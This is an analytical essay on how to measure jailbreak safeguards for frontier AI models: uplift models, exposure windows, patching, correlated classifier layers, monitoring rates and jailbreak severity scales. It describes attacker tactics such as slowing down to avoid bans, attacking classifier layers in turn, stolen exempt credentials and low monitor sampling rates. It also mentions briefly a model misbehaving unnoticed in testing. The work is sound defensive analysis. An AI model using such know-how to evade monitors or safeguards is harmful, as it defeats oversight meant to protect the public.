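The result is a curve showing the total time that red-teamers needed to get one request answered, then two, and so on. Its shape depends heavily on patching. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak takes five hours and that a novice needs 100 answers. Without patching, the novice needs about five hours however many answers they want. If every patch forces an equally long search for a new jailbreak, and each jailbreak yields three answers, the novice needs 34 jailbreaks and about 170 hours, or more than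 four working weeks. If a small change to the old jailbreak defeats each patch, the total falls back towards five hours. The time to a first break, which most published figures report, is five hours in all three cases.

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe measures how much effort account bans add for attackers in a separate evaluation with its own red team. If an attacker loses five accounts while getting 100 answers, and replacing each takes two days, bans add ten days. Testers cannot try illegal ways of getting new accounts, so experts adjust the estimate to allow for them.

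The institute defends this division by arguing that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) helps identify a drawback. Tests of single safeguards locate weak components more precisely, but tests of the combination can reveal problems that appear only when the components work together. For instance, an attacker can work slowly to avoid bans, spending more time on each jailbreak but losing fewer accounts. Adding separate measurements of time and account losses could overstate or understate the attacker's total effort. Clymer and colleagues reduce the problem by paying the main red team to avoid behaviour that would get an account banned.

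### From evasion cost to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues' uplift model takes the evasion-cost curve and asks how much harm would remain. It uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts to make the pathogen, counted here per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- T is the time an actor puts into an attempt. It varies between actors, and f_T(t) is its probability density.
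- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances that an attempt of length t succeeds with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the assistant the developer actually deploys.
- Q is the number of harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time when no safeguards interfere.
- E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which comes from the red team.

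Experts on the threat estimate a, D, T and p_none. They use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. The uplift U is the difference between two risks:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

Each integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length. The paper's formula for R(none) contains p_pre where it should almost certainly contain p_none. With p_pre, the developer would subtract an unguarded model's risk from a guarded model's, so any safeguard that worked would give a negative uplift. The paper's definition of p_none would also serve no purpose.

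One more equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice who makes Q requests a week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests give the same chance of success but take E(r) weeks longer, the time needed to evade the safeguards. If Q is 25 and evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes eight weeks, the novice needs 12 weeks instead of four.

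Suppose, for example, that there are 20 attempts a year, half lasting 4 weeks and half lasting 12, and that safeguards delay any help from the model by 8 weeks. The 4-week actors run out of time before they get help, so their chance of success is the same as it would be without AI. The 12-week actors have 4 weeks left to use the model, which gives them the same 2% chance of success as a 4-week actor with an unguarded model.

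| | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in 4 weeks | 0.2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of success in 12 weeks | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The unguarded model adds 0.68 expected successes a year and the guarded model adds 0.10, so the safeguards remove about 85% of the uplift. Multiplying either figure by D gives the expected damage. All ten of the 12-week actors still get past the safeguards every year, so the deployment failure probability is 100%. On the effort view, that probability is a poor guide to the danger, because a safeguard that everyone can eventually defeat may still use up most of the time attackers have.

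An average evasion time can be just as misleading. E(r) is random in Clymer and colleagues' model because some people find jailbreaks much faster than others. Suppose that half the actors in the example evade the safeguards at once and the other half need 16 weeks. The average is still eight weeks, but expected successes rise to 0.46 a year and the uplift more than triples to 0.34. Nearly all of that uplift comes from the fast half. A developer who reports only a red team's mean or median time therefore leaves out the fastest evasions, which matter most.

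### What the uplift model assumes

The calculation depends on six assumptions. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they invest at least two weeks, the minimum that counts as an attempt. A fixed number of attempts are spread evenly over each year. Attempts are independent. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Finally, they want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing important from more.

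Clymer and colleagues claim that a developer can make even the false assumptions conservative. This is easiest to accept for the number of answers per day, which the developer can set at the most that any stage of the project would require. It is harder to accept for the assumption that the assistant affects only time. A capable assistant might also lead more people to start the project, or keep some of them from giving up, and the developer would have to raise *a* or lengthen *T* to allow for that. The assumption about requests is also doubtful, because a novice who meets a refusal can look up that answer elsewhere and save the jailbreaks for questions only the model can answer. The real attempt would then need less evasion than the red team's curve implies.

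The same calculation can include measures outside the model. Better defences against a pandemic would lower D, and controls on laboratory supplies could lower all three success curves. The institute calls the safety case one pathway among several. It mentions such resilience as an alternative to relying on safeguards, as well as arguing that the model is too weak to be dangerous even without safeguards.

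### Three policies and a sudden jailbreak

A safety case written at launch can become outdated within weeks, so the developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper commits to three policies. First, it evaluates the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before deployment, and deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. Second, it keeps evaluating the safeguards for as long as the model is in use, giving red-teamers months to search for jailbreaks, including ones that others have shared. Third, if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works.

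The second policy avoids much of the extrapolation that the rate view depends on. A developer that tests only occasionally has to predict how the effort needed to evade its safeguards will change before the next test. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing, perhaps through a permanent bug bounty, because they consider that prediction so difficult.

The paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary and uses a simulation to check whether it is short enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. In the run shown, risk rises quickly but does not cross the threshold until three months after the jailbreak appears. A developer that needs a month for repairs could therefore take up to two months to notice the jailbreak.

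The delay arises because attempts take time, as the invented example also shows. Suppose an 8-week attempt with an unguarded model has a 4% chance of success, and the chance rises steadily between the lengths given. If a 12-week actor has already spent eight weeks on evasion when the jailbreak appears, only four weeks are left to use the model, so the jailbreak comes too late to help. Only actors who start on the day it appears or later get the full benefit. If successes are counted when attempts end, the annual rate of uplift rises from 0.10 to 0.28 four weeks after the jailbreak, 0.48 after eight weeks and 0.68 after twelve. The developer would have a little over six weeks before the rate reached a threshold of 0.4, so repairs lasting a month would leave only about two weeks to notice the jailbreak.

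In their simulation, Clymer and colleagues also assume that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves like one that never had any. They assume that an actor's chance of success grows at a rate that depends only on the current chance and the assistant available, and that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. This last assumption is optimistic if the jailbreak becomes famous, because publicity could attract people who had not planned an attempt or prompt many to start at once.

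### Uncertain inputs and cautious estimates

One objection is that the developer has replaced one unknown probability with half a dozen unknown inputs. There is little evidence about how many people make such attempts or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues concede this, describing theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They advise caution wherever a conclusion depends on the model's details, but maintain that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

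That defence is stronger when a developer asks what fraction of the uplift its safeguards remove. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply both the guarded and the unguarded uplift, so they cancel out. In the example, the fraction is 85% whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. The defence is weaker when the developer asks whether the remaining risk is below an acceptable threshold. That threshold is an absolute quantity, so a hundredfold error in the number of attempts produces a hundredfold error in the risk estimate compared with it.

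The share of uplift that safeguards remove depends on how long attackers persist. Suppose the longer attempts last 24 weeks instead of 12, and the chances of success keep rising at the same pace, to 2.2% without AI and 12% with an unguarded model. The same eight-week delay now leaves those actors 16 useful weeks and an 8% chance of success. Uplift is 1.16 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.58 with them, so the safeguards remove only half, even though they haven't changed and a red team would report the same effort to evade them.

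Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety evaluations rely too heavily on fixed benchmarks and red-teaming, and should measure how much a model increases human users' ability to cause harm compared with conventional tools. Such studies could narrow some of this uncertainty by helping to estimate the difference between p_none and p_pre, but they would not measure how many people want to cause the harm.

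When evidence is missing, Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious choices, and their effects compound. A developer that doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the increase in the chance of success will multiply its estimate of uplift by eight. Clymer and colleagues warn that such evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. A developer could respond to an inflated estimate by refusing legitimate biologists' requests, or its staff could learn to discount the warnings.

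To make the test more realistic, they suggest that red-teamers could follow the order in which a novice would need answers, or lose points for each wrong submission. Both changes would raise the measured effort needed to evade the safeguards, but would require the developer to know more about how a real project would unfold. They leave it to future work to make evaluations reliable without making them highly conservative.

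Some features of the test are also less conservative than they look. Each red-teamer is probably better at breaking safeguards than the average novice, but the first member of the public to find a jailbreak will also be better than average. Continuous testing helps because red-teamers can use the jailbreaks that the public finds, if someone shares them where red-teamers can see them.

### Harms that need few answers or little time

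The method relies on attackers needing many answers over many weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would find their safety case difficult to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. If one answer is enough, the relevant figure is E(1), the time to a first success. Patching and bans then contribute little, since the attacker finishes before they take effect. An E(1) of ten minutes will deter hardly anyone with a serious purpose, though five hours of expert work might deter a casual attacker.

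Fast attacks are a separate problem. A month for repairs is reasonable if an attempt takes several months, but far too long if an attacker can do the damage within days of finding a jailbreak. Even daily patches may then come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question, and they do not claim to have covered cybersecurity, where an attacker might want only a single working attack tool.

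They do offer a partial answer for areas with many different routes to harm, where no set of requests could be complete. The developer can choose a few tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent work, such as writing simple malware. If attackers cannot get help even with those, they probably cannot get help with harder or more obviously harmful tasks. The developer would have to support that inference with experiments or expert judgement. It needs care because, in *State of Jailbreaks*, breaking a single model took five hours for one category of harm and ten minutes for another.

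### When one person publishes a break

Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to break it assumes that each attacker must make that effort. Littlewood and colleagues noted in 1993 that some flaws allow many breaches to follow the first with little further effort, so that breaches come in clusters. A universal jailbreak is such a flaw, since finding it may take someone two months, but the next thousand users only need to copy a message.

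Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what this does to the cost to break. They consider software that many organisations use and a thief who can exploit the same unreported flaw against one victim after another. In simplified notation, the value of the exploit to the thief is

V = (s × L − c × F) / d

Here s is the chance that a theft succeeds, L is the loot, c is the chance of conviction, F is the cost of the punishment, and d is the chance that a single use reveals the flaw to the defenders, who then repair it. If the loot is $10,000, 90% of thefts succeed and no thief is convicted, a thief with one victim would pay at most $9,000 for the exploit. If each use has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, a thief with many victims can expect to use the exploit about 100 times and would pay up to $900,000. A cost to break of $50,000 would therefore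 deter a thief who can rob only one organisation, but not one who can use the same exploit against all of them.

Schechter and Smith limit their argument to thieves who avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money, and contrast them with terrorists. Someone who wants to start a pandemic has no comparable profit to weigh against the cost of an attack, so no cost is certain to deter them. A safeguard that takes a long time to break may stop them more reliably, since even a fanatic can run out of time, but once someone publishes a jailbreak, nobody else has to spend that time.

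Clymer and colleagues reply with the simulation and the three policies. They accept that the effort needed to evade the safeguards can suddenly fall to zero, and claim only that the developer has time to react. This is a reasonable answer for slow projects if the developer learns of the jailbreak. But the three months in their simulation start when the jailbreak appears, and most of that time could pass before the developer knows about it if a small group keeps it private. The continuous red team could easily miss a jailbreak that three people shared by private message, though it would eventually notice one that spread through public forums.

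In that case, the formula for the thief suggests that a defender should spend money on raising d. Doubling d halves the value of the exploit, even if the defender catches no thief and blocks no new kind of attack. For a jailbreak, d is the chance that a single use leads the developer to notice and fix it. The number of hours red-teamers needed to find the jailbreak doesn't measure this chance. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure part of it when jailbreaks are rare. Each time a red-teamer finds one, the developer makes many variations, gives each to a different member of the team, and observes how well its patching copes with them.

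## The view that breaches should be assumed and the response measured

If a jailbreak is dangerous mainly because attackers can reuse it, detecting and fixing it quickly greatly reduces the danger. Some developers and security experts therefore assume that every safeguard will eventually break. They ask how often new breaks appear, how long each stays usable, and how much an attacker could do in that time.

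The assumption is well supported, since *State of Jailbreaks* also reports that the AI Security Institute broke every frontier system it tested. The think tank CNAS (2026) writes that jailbreaks "are not going away" and wants the US government to create a central place to report them. ARI's *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* argues that defenders should make attacks difficult, expensive and risky, since they will never remove every vulnerability.

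### What developers claim

Anthropic accepts this about its own products. When it made Fable 5 available again in July 2026, the company wrote that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust" to jailbreaks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. When Anthropic praises particular safeguards, it reports what searches for jailbreaks have found so far. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes a system with "no universal jailbreak yet discovered".

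McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note in *STACK* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite defence in depth, the principle of layering safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the company's contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Of the evidence supporting that rating, the closest to a failure rate is an estimate Anthropic first published in May 2025, when it introduced its current type of classifier. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available "for 1 day out of 5–10, or less". A jailbreak counts as publicly known if people can readily find it with an internet search.

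This figure is the share of days on which a member of the public could look up a working jailbreak, not a deployment failure probability. It leaves out jailbreaks that attackers find for themselves or buy. Anthropic explains why it considers those routes less likely but gives no figure for them. OpenAI's published success rates for GPT-6 Astra are not deployment failure probabilities either.

Anthropic counts days because it thinks a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. On that view, a jailbreak that works for only an afternoon would be of little use. Anthropic admits it can't be confident about this, because someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help.

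### How often a break is open

Suppose people discover jailbreaks at random moments, at an average rate of L per year, and each jailbreak works for a time T until the developer repairs it. A break is open at a given moment only if somebody discovered it within the preceding T. The number of discoveries in a period of that length follows a Poisson distribution with mean LT, so the chance of no discovery is exp(−LT). At least one break is therefore open for this share of the time:

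1 − exp(−LT)

With four breaks a year, each open for 14 days, LT is about 0.15 and the share is about 14%. If the developer repairs each break within a day, the share falls to about 1%. These inputs are invented, but the formula also helps to interpret Anthropic's estimate of one day in every five to ten, or 10% to 20% of the time. Four public jailbreaks a year lasting roughly 10 to 20 days each would fit that estimate, as would twelve a year lasting three to seven days each.

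Faster repair makes a large difference to an attacker who needs sustained help. In the invented example, a six-month project would include about 26 days with a working jailbreak if repairs took 14 days, but only two if they took one day. Faster repair makes little difference to an attacker who needs a single answer and can wait for it, because the chance that a working jailbreak is available at some point in those six months only falls from 88% to 87%. To lower that chance further, the developer has to make jailbreaks rarer. Even if it closed every jailbreak within 24 hours, its deployment failure probability could still be close to 100% over a few years.

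### Breaks that nobody notices

The exposure window begins before the developer hears of a jailbreak, so a developer can measure its repair times precisely and still know very little about T.

Suppose a developer repairs three breaks in a year, each within a day, while a small group keeps a fourth private for 180 days. The formula works for windows of different lengths if T is their average. From its own records, the developer would calculate that a break is open 0.8% of the time. Including the private break raises the figure to 39%.

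An incident at Anthropic took far longer to detect than to contain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which ran there without the classifiers that block biological misuse. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of an outsider's tip in April 2026. But Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks, so the response took up less than 1% of the time it was exposed.

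Another failure on the same platforms lasted eleven months. From May 2025, a setting meant for internal use switched off the blocking classifiers for about 50,000 contractors, who exchanged some 133 million messages and replies with the models. The setting also switched off the logging of suspicious messages, so reviewers never received any. Anthropic later used a model to search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

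The eleven-month outage involved no jailbreak, but Anthropic had written in February that it would regard an outage of its output classifiers that let harmful questions through as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak available, only worse. It expected such outages to be rare, though this one was still going on when it published that statement.

The company regularly tested for outages by sending identical prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms to check that all three blocked the same content. But its February assessment had not considered that risk could arise on the contractor platforms.

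thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, comments that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them instead of a jailbreak that goes through them. There are other such ways. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 users whom Anthropic exempts from the biological classifiers, and an attacker might steal the credentials of one of them. Anyone estimating L would have to count these failures along with jailbreaks.

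Detection also depends on how much traffic the developer examines. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the rates at which Anthropic samples its internal traffic to look for misbehaving models, which range from 100% for some kinds of work down to 0.2% and 0.02%. If a developer monitored for misuse at the 0.2% rate, an attacker who made 50 harmful requests would have about a 10% chance of having any of them sampled, and the monitor would still have to recognise the sampled request as harmful.

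This view depends on noticing breaches. In its February report, however, Anthropic said it had given less priority to offline monitoring, in which a slower, more thorough system reviews conversations afterwards, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It relied more on its bug bounty, outside testers and contractors who search criminal markets for jailbreaks. Yet ai.rud.is reports that by August Anthropic had caught several attacks through compromised customer accounts only by looking across many requests over time.

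Long delays have also occurred outside misuse. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar concerns an April 2026 incident in which a model misbehaved during testing. Anthropic failed to notice it for about three months, and began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Whether repairs hold

After discovering a jailbreak, a developer has to block future uses that look somewhat different from the examples it has seen. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defence could learn from very few examples. They used six families of attack on three language models, each behind a classifier that screened requests. For each family, they gave the defence a small number of successful attacks and had another language model write up to 1,000 similar ones. They compared five ways of using this material to repair the system.

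Retraining the classifier worked best. After training on one example from each family of attacks, the classifier reduced the average attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by more than 15 on variants it had never seen. It refused only slightly more harmless requests. Much of the improvement came from the artificial examples. Without them, the average attack success rate after retraining was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full training set.

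The lower factor is probably the better estimate for a deployment, since attackers will vary a method that stops working. A fifteenfold reduction would lower a variant's success rate from 60% to 4%, but an attacker with 50 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A repair with this effect needs to be combined with something that limits attempts, such as account bans.

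Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so the experiment did not include an attacker who studies the repaired system and looks for attacks it still misses. They warn that attackers who know the repair method might design attacks to evade it. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it, so the experiment did not test detection. They doubt that rapid repair is enough on its own where a single answer can cause great harm.

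By February 2026, Anthropic had fixed every jailbreak it knew of from its bounty and outside testers except the latest, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped. It knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been public in at least the previous six months. It also noticed that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may block others that nobody has found.

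Some weaknesses need more than a patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that one universal jailbreak found by government testers led the company to redesign its safeguards. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. A developer therefore takes a risk by leaving a minor break open while it deals with worse ones.

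Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in the meantime. The retrained classifier blocked over 99% of attempts using the reported technique, which is close to what Peng and colleagues found for attacks of the same kind. That rate does not measure how well the classifier blocks variants. Anthropic has since set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten the time between a report and a response.

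The formula can account for failed repairs. Suppose each repair has a three in four chance of failing because somebody finds a working variant at once. The developer then needs four repairs on average to close a break, so the average window is four times as long. With four breaks a year and one-day repairs, at least one break is open about 4% of the time instead of 1%. With 14-day repairs, the share rises from 14% to 46%.

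This approach works only if the developer controls the running model. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* contrasts the repaired Fable 5 with an open-weight model on which a known jailbreak still works. People can download open-weight models and run them themselves, and nobody can recall the copies, so the exposure window has no end.

### When layers fail together

Layers are supposed to make breaks rarer and so reduce L, but multiplying their failure rates may not show by how much. If an input classifier misses 1% of the attacks in a test and an output classifier also misses 1%, the product is 0.01%, or one attack in 10,000.

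Multiplying two classifiers' miss rates gives the rate at which attacks get past both only if the classifiers fail independently. When each misses 1% of attacks in testing, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0, if each catches everything the other misses, to 1%, if they miss exactly the same attacks.

Even weak dependence has a large effect. For two layers that each miss a share p of attacks, with a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that gets past both is

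p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 1% and a correlation of only 0.1, this comes to about 0.11%, eleven times the product.

Reliability engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. A factory may install two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood in the pump room stops both. In the simplest model that engineers use, the beta-factor model, a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together. If each of n components fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail is roughly

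βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p = 1% and β = 10%, two components fail together about 0.108% of the time and three about 0.100%. The third adds almost no protection, because extra components cannot bring the probability of joint failure below βp, which is 0.1% here. Engineers therefore look for whatever the components share, such as a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew. They separate the components or use different designs, and they estimate β from records of past failures.

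Safeguards can also fail for the same reason. A model and its classifiers may have been trained on similar data and apply the same definition of a harmful request, so an attack that gets past one may get past all of them. In Anthropic's eleven-month failure, a single setting disabled both the classifiers and the logs that might have revealed the problem.

Past failures are a weaker guide to future ones when someone is searching for new ways to break the safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built a layered pipeline that reduced the success rate of standard attacks on one set of harmful requests to 0%, then achieved a 71% success rate with a method that attacked the layers in turn. An attacker who finds better attacks than those tested can succeed more often than the product of the layers' miss rates, and even more often than the upper limit of 1%.

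Making layers more independent can deprive them of useful context. McKenzie and colleagues hid the user's request from their output classifier so that whatever fooled the input classifier would not reach it directly. Cunningham and colleagues instead merged their two classifiers into one. The combined classifier needed more computing power, but their red-teamers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, evidently because the added context helped more than separation would have.

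A developer can measure dependence between layers by keeping the attacks that get past one layer and trying them on the next. Suppose the input classifier misses 100 of 10,000 attacks. The output classifier stops 99% of all 10,000, but only 90 of those 100. The joint miss rate is then 0.1%, ten times what the developer would get by multiplying the two classifiers' separate miss rates.

### Evidence for detection and repair times

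To support a claim about exposure windows, a developer needs to know when somebody first used each break, when the developer noticed it, and when the repair took effect. Repair logs contain the last two dates. To find the first, the developer has to search old conversations for earlier uses of the same method, as Anthropic did with its contractors' transcripts. The search can go back only as far as the records do, so a developer with 30 days of records cannot tell a break that began 31 days ago from one that began a year ago.

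Leaving out breaks that are still open also distorts the average repair time. Suppose a developer has closed three breaks, after 5, 10 and 15 days, and a fourth has been open for 40. The average for the completed repairs is 10 days. A standard estimate from survival analysis divides the total of 70 days that the four breaks were open by the three repairs, which gives about 23 days. This estimate assumes that an open break is equally likely to close on any given day. Any repair time estimated from Anthropic's statement that it had repaired all but the most recent jailbreak would need the same correction.

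A lack of findings from the channels used to look for jailbreaks is harder to interpret. Anthropic acknowledges that finding nothing in its searches of private forums and markets could mean that no jailbreaks exist or that the searchers did not get into the right places. thezvi takes the August report to show that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a lack of findings from those other channels is weaker evidence that there are no new jailbreaks.

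Published cases of misuse have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company detected between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved scientists whose work might have supported biological weapons, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) covers how Anthropic blocked them. These cases show that monitoring catches some people. They would better support a claim about exposure if they included the date each operation began, but they would still leave out everyone the company missed.

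A blind test would address that gap. Red-teamers would use working jailbreaks from ordinary accounts without warning the monitors, then record how many the monitors noticed and how quickly. In a similar exercise in early 2026, a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched.

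A small blind test would still leave the monitors' detection rate highly uncertain. If they noticed eight of ten planted jailbreaks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Narrowing it to roughly ten percentage points either way would take about 60 jailbreaks, and few red teams have that many different ones that work. They could reach that number by varying a handful, as Clymer and colleagues suggest for testing patches, but the result would then apply mainly to jailbreaks that resemble that handful.

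## The view that breaks should be graded rather than given a probability

A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to decide at once whether to take the model offline, call in its engineers or put the problem in a queue, before it has enough data to estimate an exposure window. Some developers and policy researchers therefore want to grade each known jailbreak by how much it offers attackers and how easily they could use it, without estimating the probability of an attack. Anthropic drafted such a scale in the summer of 2026, after it and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was.

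### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes it as a restricted version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the safeguards and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the model, which was the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic then cut off public access entirely.

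The administration stressed that the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described the jailbreak as potential, narrow and non-universal, and said it had received only verbal evidence.

There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Fable 5's safeguards kept much of Mythos's hacking ability from the public, and a company the government trusted had reported a way past them. If the jailbreak was as serious as officials feared, each day spent establishing the details gave attackers another day to use it.

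Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could find the same software flaws, so an attacker who wanted those flaws gained nothing by breaking Fable 5. Defenders also look for flaws to fix them, so Anthropic does not try to block all such work. It wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, and from automatically writing code that exploits flaws.

The reply is strong, but it covers only the flaws the researchers had found. Officials also had to consider what someone might achieve by using the same technique on harder tasks, because a few unimpressive results do not establish the most that a jailbreak can do.

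The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July with the retrained classifier in place. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities. Anthropic concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks or respond to them.

### Anthropic's draft scale

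In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the proposal follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 for an informational finding to CJS-4 for a critical one. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

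Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information available. The top score of 4 goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who must sort good results from bad still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks and types of attack on which the technique works, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

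The other two scores concern how soon a jailbreak could become a practical problem. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The draft separates skill at hacking from skill at manipulating language models. A jailbreak that helped elite hackers but took rare prompting skill to use would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. The scores would be reversed for a jailbreak that anyone could use but that yielded only what beginners' guides already contain.

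Reviewers add up the scores and use a table to convert the sum into a provisional level, which they may then raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produces a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer has no prospect of a fix, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with others that remain unfixed.

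If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is graded CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month would have received a serious grade, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, although the model would do the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

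If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is complete, that jailbreak would be CJS-0 too. Anthropic has an obvious reason to like a rule that would have settled its recent dispute in its favour. The rule is still defensible, since it follows from the idea that a model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to what attackers can already do. But it makes the choice of baseline decisive, and the draft leaves that choice to the developer's own reviewers.

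Reviewers who compare a jailbreak with competing products can also miss a shared problem. Suppose five companies release equally capable models and someone jailbreaks all five. An attacker who loses access to one can use the other four, so each jailbreak, assessed separately, might count as no gain, even though together they could have helped attackers a great deal. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing the jailbreaks with the tools that existed before any of the five models came out.

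### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. This framework also covers only cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and will take comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* reports that the Forum advises people not to rely on it in the meantime.

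The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each score roughly as follows.

| | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable in attacks as a model with no safeguards |
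| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending on computation, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

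Reviewers add the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating between low and critical. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score and uses it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the others. For example, criminals already sell attacks that knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic. A jailbreak that gets a model to launch an ordinary attack like this has a capability gain of zero, and would score higher only if the attack were better than those on sale. The developer should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but its usual policies and ordinary security ratings are enough to do so.

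The two scales are so similar that Tom's Hardware suspects Anthropic helped to write the Forum's, though it has no confirmation. They still differ in ways that could change a grade. Anthropic reserves its top score for capability gain for help that would matter to experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same kind of model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely disables the safeguards of a model only slightly better than existing tools could therefore get the top score from the Forum and a low score from Anthropic.

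The two scales also treat secrecy differently. On Anthropic's scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, even if that person found it in an afternoon. The Forum gives its lowest score to techniques that are expensive or difficult to find. The Forum's test seems better, because if a technique is easy to find, a second person could find it just as quickly, even if the first keeps it confidential.

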